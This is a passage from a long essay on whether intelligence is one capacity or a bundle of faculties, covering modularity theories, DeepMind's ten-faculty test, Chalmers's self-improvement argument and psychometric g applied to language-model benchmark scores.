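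The philosopher Jerry Fodor revived Gall's approach in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A *module*, in his sense, does one job quickly and automatically, without using what the person knows about other things. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. Someone who has just measured the lines still sees one as longer, so the process that judges length evidently doesn't use the measurement. But Fodor thought only perception and language worked like this. He held that deciding what to believe isn't modular, because it can draw on anything a person knows. His modules therefore leave out much of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

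Howard Gardner went further in *Frames of Mind*, published the same year. He proposed seven intelligences, for language, logic and mathematics, music, space, bodily movement, other people and oneself. Part of his evidence was that brain injuries can destroy one ability and spare another. The Soviet composer Vissarion Shebalin, for instance, kept writing music after strokes took away most of his language. Gardner later added an eighth intelligence, for recognising plants and animals, and it is not clear what would limit the number.

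In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky tried to explain how a bundle of parts could be intelligent when none of the parts is. He proposed that when a child builds a tower of blocks, one simple process finds a block, another grasps it and another puts it on the pile. Minsky called these processes agents and thought a mind was a very large number of them, organised in the right way.

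### No single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer the strongest current version of this view. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But they hold that generality has a huge number of dimensions, because a system can be good at achieving one kind of goal in one kind of environment and very bad with other goals or environments.

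Suppose a researcher tries to reduce all this to one number anyway. She sorts mental work into types of task, gives each type a weight, measures a machine on each and combines the results, perhaps with a penalty for serious gaps. Her model, Model X, gives the machine 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result, and that nothing about the machine determines which model is right.

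The decathlon has the same problem. At the 1984 Olympics, Daley Thompson scored no more points than Jürgen Hingsen had when he set the world record. New scoring tables introduced the next year put Thompson 15 points ahead for the same two performances.

Some comparisons still come out the same whatever the weights. An athlete who beats another in all ten events ranks first under any sensible scoring table. In the same way, a machine that does better than another at every kind of task is more intelligent under both Model X and Model Y. The choice of weights matters only when each machine is better at something. A system far more capable than the most capable person in every domain would therefore count as superintelligent on any weighting. "Human-level" is harder to define, because a machine that beats people at some things and loses at others may be above or below them depending on the weights.

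Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object that "human-level" is a shifting standard, since people stopped regarding chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines mastered it. They add that the standard favours what humans happen to be good at. People can't detect electrical fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but it would be unfair to count this against their intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that people differ so much in upbringing, education and access to tools that "human" doesn't name a definite level of performance, and concludes that "human-level" expresses a sociological comparison.

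Anyone who equates human abilities with general intelligence can fairly be accused of favouring humans. The charge is weaker against someone who only wants to know whether a machine can do what people do, because that person has chosen the human range of tasks on purpose. They still have to decide which people to compare the machine with and how to judge it if it does well on some tasks and poorly on others.

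Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single capacity underlies most mental tasks. If one did, much of the difficulty would disappear. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to make computers do it, but there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. Yet leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human thought. They acknowledge that the amount of information lost in a single score depends on how weakly the abilities correlate. Their view that the correlations are weak between species and, to some extent, within them is an empirical claim.

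Because their view measures intelligence on many scales, it also implies that a single test result proves less about a machine's overall intelligence. When an image classifier mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, an error no person would make, the mistake shows only a blind spot, and people have blind spots too, including the Müller-Lyer illusion. Critics have taken such errors as proof that these systems understand nothing, and a failure that basic would put the classifier far below people if there were only one scale. Likewise, a machine that scores high on an IQ test may be able to do little else, like the puzzle-solving program that Legg and Hutter imagined.

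This reasoning could make claims about machine intelligence impossible to refute, because a defender could dismiss every failure as one more blind spot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this by objecting only to conclusions drawn from one task or a small range of tasks, so failures across many kinds of task would still be strong evidence against a machine's intelligence.

### Parts that depend on one another

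*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), describes the mind as a "supersystem" of specialised processes that need one another, though a list of faculties can make them seem independent. Some of these processes do jobs inside the mind rather than in the world. Yudkowsky compares them to the heart, which supplies the body with oxygen and does not itself run down prey, but without which a person could not hunt at all.

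Yudkowsky's main example is picturing a triangular light bulb. When he tried it, he saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges. He suggests that the word "triangular" first made him picture a flat shape, which conflicted with the solid bulb and became a pyramid. He thinks the pyramid was then made of glass because he knew bulbs are, and its edges became smooth because he knew sharp glass is dangerous. All this took less than a second. He offers the example only as an illustration, because people can't observe most of their own thinking. But it suggests why separate scores for vision and memory might poorly predict how well a system does a task that requires both.

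Yudkowsky also argued that AI researchers need to understand what people share, which he thought was vast compared with what makes one person slightly more intelligent than another. If an eye needed five parts, each dependent on a separate gene carried by a fifth of the population, only one person in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. Natural selection can therefore build complicated, interdependent machinery only from genes that nearly everybody has. If he is right, a faculty vital to intelligence might hardly show up in studies of how people differ, because everyone has it.

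### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a test based on the idea that intelligence is a bundle of faculties. Their taxonomy has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties because each combines several basic ones. The taxonomy divides every faculty further. Memory, for example, includes remembering to buy milk when you get to the shop and forgetting outdated information.

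The test has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the machine many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private, so that it can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party checks them.
2. A large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the machine outperforms. The ten percentages are its cognitive profile.

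The requirement to test people and machines under equal conditions is hard to meet. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate whole systems, including any built-in tools. But if a machine can search the internet during a history quiz, the people in the sample would need the same access, and the quiz would then test searching rather than memory. Good tests are also missing for half the taxonomy. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, they opened a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where they thought the gaps were largest.

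They describe a machine that scores above the median in all ten faculties as able to match at least half the sample. This standard is more demanding than it seems, because at least half the sample would fail it. The proportion of adults who would pass depends on how strongly the faculties correlate. It would be one in 1,024 if they were statistically independent and half if they were perfectly correlated. With independent faculties, the chance that a given person reached the 99th percentile in all ten would be one in 10²⁰. A machine that did so might have no single ability beyond human reach and still have a combination of abilities that no person has ever had.

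The taxonomy is not evidence that the mind is a bundle of faculties. Burnell and colleagues say it covers what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. Someone who thinks intelligence is a single capacity could use the same ten tests and expect the scores to correlate. Legg, whom Oldenburg and colleagues cite as holding that view, co-wrote the framework.

### Two machines and several rankings

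An invented example shows how much depends on combining the ten results. The figures are percentages of the adult sample that each machine outperforms.

| Faculty | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 40 | 58 |
| Generation | 99 | 62 |
| Attention | 95 | 55 |
| Learning | 10 | 52 |
| Memory | 99 | 66 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 64 |
| Metacognition | 30 | 53 |
| Executive functions | 60 | 56 |
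| Problem solving | 97 | 60 |
| Social cognition | 72 | 54 |
| **Mean** | **70** | **58** |
| **Minimum** | **10** | **52** |
| **Faculties above the human median** | **7** | **10** |

Machine A has the higher mean, but Machine B has the higher minimum and more faculties above the median. A small drop in B's scores would reverse its lead in the number of faculties above the median. If each of B's scores fell by five points, only six of its faculties would be above the median and A would lead on that measure too, though B would still have a much higher minimum.

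The mean lets a strength make up for a weakness, while the minimum ignores every strength. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that runs from one to the other. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average is

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*).

Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary mean. Lower values penalise weaknesses more, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. At *p* = 0, the formula is undefined and the geometric mean replaces it, giving A 58.4 and B 57.8. At *p* = −1, A gets 41.6 and B gets 57.6.

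Fourati argues that an ordinary mean can make a machine look general when it lacks something essential, but that the minimum is too harsh because it doesn't change until the weakest ability improves. He therefore averages M(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By that measure, A scores about 57.4 and B about 57.8. The method is a sensible compromise, but the ranking still depends on the range chosen for *p*. Another researcher could defend a different range, and a slightly different one would put A ahead.

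A machine scored by the percentage of people it outperforms also can't score above 100, whether it reasons slightly better than the best adult in the sample or a thousand times better. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure distance from the human average in standard deviations, which could in principle keep rising. But they suggest capping it, at three for instance, so that extreme results don't outweigh the rest. The cap makes sense for their purpose, which is to measure how *jagged* a profile is, meaning how far its pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human one. Anyone measuring how far machines have surpassed people would have to remove it.

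### What follows for machines

On the bundle view, a machine's generality depends on how many of the faculties it has, so engineers can add them one at a time, using whatever method suits each. Van Rooij and colleagues denied that anyone could assemble a mind this way, but they relied on the proof that Guerzhoy faulted. Yudkowsky's account gives a better reason for caution. If the faculties depend on one another, engineers also have to make them work together, since an excellent memory is of little use to a planner that cannot consult it. Progress could then look slow for a long time and speed up suddenly when engineers connect the last few parts.

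A missing faculty can also block a whole job. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, though they say researchers have yet to establish how each faculty affects practical work. Suppose a hospital pharmacist's job consists of 20 tasks, three of which involve remembering to check on a patient some days later. A machine without that kind of memory could do the other 17, or 85% of the tasks, if a colleague took over those three, but it couldn't do the job at all if the tasks couldn't be separated. Morris and colleagues suggest that jagged systems are therefore more likely to work alongside people, whereas systems with an even profile might rapidly replace people once the systems became cheap enough.

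A system's strengths can hide a gap in its abilities for a while. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues describe systems that can't keep learning as having a kind of amnesia, because they must take in the context again in every interaction. Developers can partly compensate by giving such a system a long file of notes to reread each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of general ability. The warning is fair as a point about reliability, but people also make up for poor memories with diaries, so a workaround that held up in practice would be hard to dismiss as an illusion.

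The bundle view matters most for the question of whether machines can exceed people. AI Impacts (2014) points out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than people at many of those skills. It might seem "very super-human" rather than "human-level". Suppose the human median is 100 in every faculty and a machine starts from zero in each. If its slowest faculty gains 5 points a year, it will take 20 years to reach 100, and by then a faculty that gains 15 points a year will be at 300.

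This result depends on the faster faculties continuing to improve past the human level. They might stop there if machines learned only by imitating people, or if a task left no room for improvement, as with reading a clearly printed word. But machines have already gone well past the human level in arithmetic and chess. Unless most faculties stall near that level, it would be a strange coincidence for a machine to match people in every faculty without exceeding them in any. Even a machine that exceeded people in most faculties could fall short of Chalmers's AI+ if that meant beating the most capable person at everything, because the last faculty to catch up might have only just reached the human average.

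### An explosion without a single intelligence

Chalmers shows that Good's argument for ever more intelligent machines does not need a single scale of intelligence, though it seems to. His version uses two abilities, G and H. G is *self-amplifying*, meaning that systems with more of it are better at creating systems with more of it. H is an ability that people care about for its own sake and that rises with G. He suggests programming ability as G and some kind of reasoning as H.

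Let G(*x*) be how much of the ability a system *x* has, and G′(*x*) the most that *x* could give a system it created. Chalmers assumes that people can create a system with more of the ability than they have, so G′(us) is greater than G(us). He also assumes that, among the systems that follow, multiplying G by some factor multiplies G′ by at least that factor.

Suppose people build a system, AI₁, with δ times their own programming ability, where δ is greater than 1. AI₁ can create systems at least δ times as good as the best that people can create. Since people created AI₁, it can build an AI₂ at least δ times as good as AI₁. The same step applies to AI₂, and after *n* generations ability has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

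Chalmers requires only that a large enough increase in G will raise H to any level, however high, so H can grow more slowly than G. If a hundredfold rise in reasoning needed a thousandfold rise in programming ability, the rise in reasoning would take 73 generations instead of 49. In principle, the process could start with a machine well below people in most faculties, provided it was good enough at improving itself or designing other systems.

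The assumption about G′ is substantial. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thinks small gains in ability may produce larger gains in what a designer can build. His example is Turing, whose relatively small advantage in ability over an average person made a larger difference to what he could design.

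### Where the correlation fails

Someone who believes in separate faculties will find the link from G to H the more doubtful part. Chalmers calls the strength of such correlations "a substantive open question" and allows that abilities that occur together in people may not do so in machines. In a current version of the argument, once AI can automate AI research, it will repair all its own weaknesses. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, says this may be right but gives several reasons the weaknesses could last.

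Some results are hard to check. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, so a machine can practise programming millions of times and learn from each attempt. Nobody has a comparable way to score business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good. Let H be the ability to choose strategies that succeed over ten years. Rewriting the learning program a thousand times in an afternoon wouldn't produce any new ten-year results. A better program might learn more from old records, so H could rise for a while, but it might then level off while G kept growing.

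Context is another obstacle. Toner describes a colleague at Georgetown University who manages grants through several awkward computer systems. Some of the written guidance is out of date, and the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them. No document contains all of this, so a machine can't simply read it. Other work involves opponents who try to make the machine fail. Still other work requires physical skill. For example, Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments and rebuilds them when they don't quite work.

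Chalmers suggests that where G and H don't rise together, G may still correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have H. In his example, skill at design won't make a designer happy, but it might make her better at creating happy systems. This argument works fairly well for physical skills, since an excellent programmer who is clumsy in a laboratory may still be able to write the software for a dexterous robot. It works less well when results are hard to check, because a designer who can't tell good strategy from bad also can't tell whether she has built a good strategist.

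Even if the correlation fails, g would still go far beyond the human level, along with any abilities that did follow it, while other abilities lagged behind. Toner thinks such unevenness is consistent with AI eventually surpassing people at most things or even everything. The unevenness would change the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them, which could be long enough to matter a great deal.

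### One learner behind many faculties

Faculties that look separate in a test may all come from the same learning mechanism. A child isn't born knowing English, long division or the rules of football, and may learn all of them in much the same way. Some support for this comes from Mriganka Sur and colleagues, who rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally receives signals from the ears. It then developed cells that responded to the orientation of lines, much as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use this cortex to detect light. The tissue seems to have learned to process whatever signals reached it.

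Evidence from machines strengthens the objection. Engineers have used essentially the same kind of neural network, trained in much the same way, to translate, write programs and prove theorems. In 2002, Yudkowsky blamed the earlier failures of AI on the search for a single essence of intelligence. He dismissed neural networks as merely *generic*, meaning that they could learn many separate problems, and wrote that "Genericity is not the same as generality." The success of large networks since then counts against his explanation.

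His bundle view could still be true of a developed mind, even if it is false of the process that created that mind. A simple learning rule may produce a network with many specialised parts that depend on one another, even though nobody designed them separately.

If learning produces the other faculties, it shouldn't be listed alongside them as one of ten. Machine A outperforms only 10% of people at learning. Improving its learning might in time improve its perception and metacognition too, whereas improving its memory for facts would not. Morris and colleagues expect AI to remain jagged, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning and remove its remaining weaknesses. Engineers would then not have to build the missing faculties one by one.

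The obstacles Toner describes are mostly missing feedback and missing information, which a better learning mechanism can only partly make up for. If many abilities shared one learning mechanism, machines would therefore probably still be uneven in ability, and weakest where experience is scarce or slow to arrive. Improving that mechanism should also improve many abilities at once, so scores on quite different tasks should tend to rise together.

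## Whether mental abilities rise together, in people and in machines

Scores on different mental tests rise together in people. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. In one group, marks in classics had a correlation of 0.83 with marks in French and 0.66 with the ability to tell musical notes apart. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores follow a rising straight line exactly, and 0 means that they have no overall tendency to rise or fall together.

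People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. The average correlation between different kinds of test is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to research reviewed by Ilić and Gignac (2024) in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Other researchers have found the pattern in many human cultures and in orangutans, dogs and deer. The correlation is strong enough to need explaining, but it leaves plenty of room for someone to be better at some tests than others. With a correlation of 0.45, scores on one test predict only about 20% of the variation in scores on another (0.45 squared).

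Spearman's explanation was a single quantity, *g*, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists found that tests also form clusters, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model arranges these in three levels. The lowest level contains narrow abilities, such as quantitative reasoning. The middle level contains about 16 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, short-term memory and processing speed. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and psychologists often measure it with Raven's matrices, which are grids of patterns with one piece missing. They can test short-term memory by asking someone to repeat a string of digits. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, so the model puts *g* at the top. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) point out in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that people often mistake this model for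 a theory of how the mind works, when it only describes how scores vary together.

### From correlations to a general factor

Researchers often measure the strength of a general factor with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. The calculation is simple when *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance *k*. The best weights are then equal, and the method requires their squares to add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√*k*. The variance of the weighted sum is

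(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* = 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*.

The first *k* on the left comes from the tests' own variances, and *k*(*k* − 1)*r* comes from the correlations between them. Dividing by the total variance gives the share that the first component explains:

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*

If every pair among ten tests correlates at 0.4, the first principal component explains (1 + 3.6)/10, or 46%, of the variance, while each of the other nine explains 6%. A moderate correlation is therefore enough to produce a dominant component. For real human tests, Conway and colleagues put the first component's share at 40 to 60%.

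The share also depends on the number of tests. With the same correlation of 0.4, four tests would give 55% and a hundred would give 41%. Even four uncorrelated tests would give 25%. Percentages based on different numbers of tests are therefore hard to compare. So are percentages from different methods. *Factor analysis*, a closely related method, is designed to count only the variation that tests share, so it usually gives a lower figure for the same scores.

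### A general factor without a general ability

This arithmetic doesn't depend on why the tests correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes it. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare such a capacity to temperature, which makes all the thermometers in a room rise together, and a purely statistical g to an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing without making any of them richer.

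In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how g could be like the index. He supposed that the mind contains many separate elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, whose strengths vary independently from person to person with a variance of 1, and each test score is the sum of the strengths of 500 bonds. Two such tests share about 250 bonds. Each score has a variance of 500, and the shared bonds give the two scores a covariance of about 250, so the correlation is about 250/500, or 0.5.

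In general, tests that each use a fraction *p* of the bonds will correlate at about *p*. If each test used 40% of the bonds, ten tests would produce the 46% component calculated above. Yet probably none of the 1,000 bonds would be used in all ten tests, because the chance for any given bond is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000.

Thomson never said what the bonds were, and random sampling doesn't explain why tests form clusters. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised other objections, for instance that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, and that scores for repeating digits forwards correlate only modestly with scores for repeating them backwards, although the tasks are very similar. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all the evidence behind these objections is robust.

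In 2016, Kovacs and Conway addressed the first two problems with *process overlap theory*, which replaces the bonds with psychological processes. Many tests draw on executive attention processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, while fewer draw on spatial or verbal processes. The theory therefore predicts both clusters and a general factor, although no single process contributes to every test question.

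The theory also treats attention as a bottleneck. In its mathematical version, a strong spatial process can make up for a weak spatial one, but it can't make up for poor attention. Someone with a 90% chance of meeting a puzzle's spatial demands and a 50% chance of meeting its attentional demands would solve it 45% of the time. Perfect spatial ability would raise that to only 50%.

Conway and colleagues admit that the original theory treated the executive system as a "black box". Frischkorn and von Bastian (*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, 2021) reanalysed data on three candidate executive processes: inhibition, switching between tasks and clearing items from working memory. They found that these were moderately related to general processing speed. That is awkward for the theory, because speed is one of the things that defenders of a real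 g have suggested it might be.

### Abilities that help one another

In a third account, *mutualism*, abilities start out separate and come to correlate because each helps the others grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow harder explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. Van der Maas and colleagues express this with an equation borrowed from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

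d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ, summed over every other ability *j*

Here *x*ᵢ is the current level of an ability, *a*ᵢ is how fast it grows, *K*ᵢ is the level it would reach on its own, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps it. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ.

Suppose that vocabulary and reasoning help each other with a strength of 0.2. Anna's limit is 100 for both, so both settle at 125. Ben's limit is 120 for vocabulary and 100 for reasoning. His vocabulary settles at about 146 and his reasoning at about 129, so he reasons slightly better than Anna even though their reasoning limits are the same. Across many children whose two limits were independent and equally variable, the final abilities would correlate at 0.38 without any common cause.

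Van der Maas and colleagues note that if every ability helps every other equally, mutualism implies the same covariances as a single factor that affects every test equally. A single round of testing couldn't distinguish the two explanations, but following people as they develop could. For *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Kievit and colleagues followed 785 adolescents and young adults. Those who started with better vocabularies made larger gains in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning made larger gains in vocabulary. A model in which the two abilities help each other fitted the data better than one based on g.

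Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same thing in 227 children aged six to eight. Their simulations suggested that the study would almost certainly have favoured a rival model if that model had been true. These results support mutualism, but they concern only two abilities, and the 2017 paper concludes only that mutual help partly explains why abilities correlate.

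### What defenders of g answer

Defenders point out that g hardly depends on which tests a psychologist chooses. Krakauer cites a 2004 study by Wendy Johnson and colleagues in which the g factors from different batteries correlated above 0.95. Such high correlations would be surprising if g were an accident of test design, but Thomson's model predicts similar ones. If two batteries each contained twenty tests and every test used a random half of the bonds, their total scores would correlate at about 0.95, because each battery would cover nearly all the bonds.

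They also note that g predicts success at school and work, and even health. But an index can predict well without causing anything. Gignac argued against mutualism on the grounds that g is already stable at age three, when abilities have had little time to strengthen one another. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong.

A more serious difficulty for defenders of g is that researchers still disagree about what it is after a century of work. The candidates include mental energy, mental speed, working memory, and the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that all three accounts could be partly right. The positive manifold is one of the most secure findings in psychology, but it doesn't establish that intelligence is a single capacity.

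Even if differences between people had a common cause, that cause wouldn't have to be what makes thinking possible. People whose neurons worked faster might do better on every test, but fast neurons alone wouldn't give anyone language. Van der Maas and colleagues similarly say that one general factor doesn't imply one intelligence module in the brain. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that the most important mental machinery is the part everyone shares.

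### The same analysis on language models

A researcher can run the same analysis on AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. They used twelve tests of mathematics, reading, knowledge and everyday reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor explained 66% of the variation. Both figures are higher than is usual for people.

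The difference from people is probably smaller than it looks. Three of the tests covered different areas of knowledge but correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were practically the same test. None of the tests covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. AI tests are also often much longer than human ones, which reduces noise in the scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, close to the 0.55 to 0.60 found between the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test.

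Ilić and Gignac expected four broad abilities below the general factor, as in the human hierarchy, but that statistical model failed. Only knowledge and reading formed a group of their own. The researchers called the general factor "artificial general ability" because the scores might reflect what models had learned rather than intelligence. Gignac had earlier proposed that AGI should mean the positive manifold itself, not a level of ability. Oddly, a collection of very weak models would have AGI under that definition, as long as some were weaker than others at everything.

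Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 more recent models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in scores. They then gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology: Raven's matrices, a search for tokens hidden in boxes, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks.

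However, scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated only 0.09 with that average. With so few models, the true correlation could easily be above 0.6, so this is weak evidence for a separate ability. Still, the general factor might be weaker if more benchmarks used pictures.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations from a July 2026 leaderboard, all with scores on twelve chosen benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons. The first component explained 79% of the variation in scores, and a standard check gave no evidence for a second factor.

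Zhu then tried to predict models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work from their scores on the other eleven. A model's average score on the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the benchmark left out. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, but the improvement disappeared with some other statistical methods, which made worse predictions overall. For most purposes, then, a single number describes the differences between these models quite well, but it may miss something.

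### Whether the general factor is breaking up

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variation in these models' scores.

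He also divided the models by release date and analysed four of the tests, leaving out science. The share fell from 92% to 64% with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a long series of steps before they answer. But the 64% comes from only four models. In a sample that small, some tests will correlate by chance, so the table also gives a rough estimate of the average share that four unrelated tests would produce.

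| Release period | Models | First component | Unrelated tests, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | about 70% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | about 45% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | about 50% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% | about 60% |

The first and last figures are close to what chance would produce, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how strong the general factor was in those periods. A second factor seems to appear in the last period, but Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm it.

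A better comparison uses all five tests in the two middle periods, with seven models in each, and there the share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes this to laboratories adopting different designs and specialising. But average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and as models approach full marks on a test, more of the remaining difference between them is noise. Noise in one test doesn't correlate with anything, so the share could fall even if the models' abilities hadn't changed.

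Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of trade-offs, in which improving one skill in a model weakens another. But removing the factor can produce this average without any trade-off. If *k* tests all correlate equally, removing the first component leaves correlations of −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests.

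Among those correlations, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These pairs somewhat resemble the broad abilities in the human hierarchy. Zhu's leaderboard dates from well after reasoning models arrived, and its benchmarks still correlated at 0.79 on average, so if the general factor is breaking up, it has not gone very far.

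### A common trend can look like a common ability

Newer models tend to be better at everything, and that alone could create a general factor. Suppose five skills are unrelated, but each improves by 10 points a year for five years because laboratories keep spending more on all of them. Individual models' scores on each skill also vary independently around the trend, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Across all the models, any two skills would then correlate at about 0.89, and the first component would explain 91% of the variation. This is almost exactly what Krakauer found for his five tests.

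The trend does not fully explain the correlations. When Krakauer compared each model's scores with those predicted from its release date, the first component still explained 77% of the variation, and all ten correlations were still positive. Zhu made a similar adjustment but measured the first factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common. That share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been anything from a slight rise to a fall of more than 30 percentage points.

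Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 reasoning tasks and argued that the dominant factor mainly reflected size, measured by the number of adjustable values (parameters) in a model. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. In his preferred statistical model, two large factors replaced the dominant one. But a version that rescaled the scores without accounting for size produced nearly the same two factors, so the split seems to come mostly from the rescaling.

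The factor could be a stand-in for size and still reflect something real. If enlarging a network makes it better at all 19 tasks, size is a common cause of those abilities, and one that engineers can change on purpose, whereas psychologists have nothing comparable for g. It is unclear whether a larger network improves one general process or many separate ones. Thomson's model would fit the second possibility, with a larger network having more bonds.

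Two other explanations are harder to control for statistically. Laboratories train their models on much of the same text from the internet, so a model that has learned more of it will know more history and more chemistry, even if it uses separate processes for each. Laboratories also know which benchmarks customers look at, and one that prepares its model carefully for all of them will beat a less careful rival on each.

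The tests may also overlap. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) observes that psychologists try to design tests whose scores have one identifiable cause, whereas benchmark developers collect very large numbers of questions to represent a subject. Two large collections of written questions will almost inevitably require some of the same skills, at the very least reading.

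### How to tell a mechanism from a trend

Zhu notes that separating calendar effects from real improvement would require testing older and newer models at the same time and under the same conditions, which a leaderboard can't provide. Even such a test wouldn't show why the newer models were better. To find out, researchers would have to change one ability and see what happened to the others.

Researchers could start with forty copies of one model, so that all had the same size, age and original training data. They would give twenty copies extra training in geometry and the other twenty the same amount of training on unrelated text. They would then test all forty on law, translation, planning and picture puzzles, using questions that no developer had seen.

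If the general factor in AI came only from a common trend, the geometry training would improve only geometry. If it came from overlapping processes, scores would also rise on tests that use some of the same steps as geometry, perhaps planning and picture puzzles. If it came from a single capacity and the training had strengthened that capacity, scores would rise on every test, and most on the tests most closely tied to the general factor. If mutualism were right, scores on other tests would change little at first. But if all forty copies then studied other subjects, those that knew more geometry should learn at least some of those subjects faster.

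The results might still be hard to interpret. Intensive training in one subject can make a network forget others, so a fall in translation scores wouldn't rule out a common mechanism. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with several other subjects in place of geometry. Even so, it would be far easier to do with machines than with people, because researchers can't make identical copies of a person.

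Such an experiment would not show how capable the models are, because correlations depend only on how models compare with one another. Subtracting 30 points from every model's planning score would leave all the correlations unchanged, even if it put every model below the human average.

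## Whether existing machines are already generally intelligent

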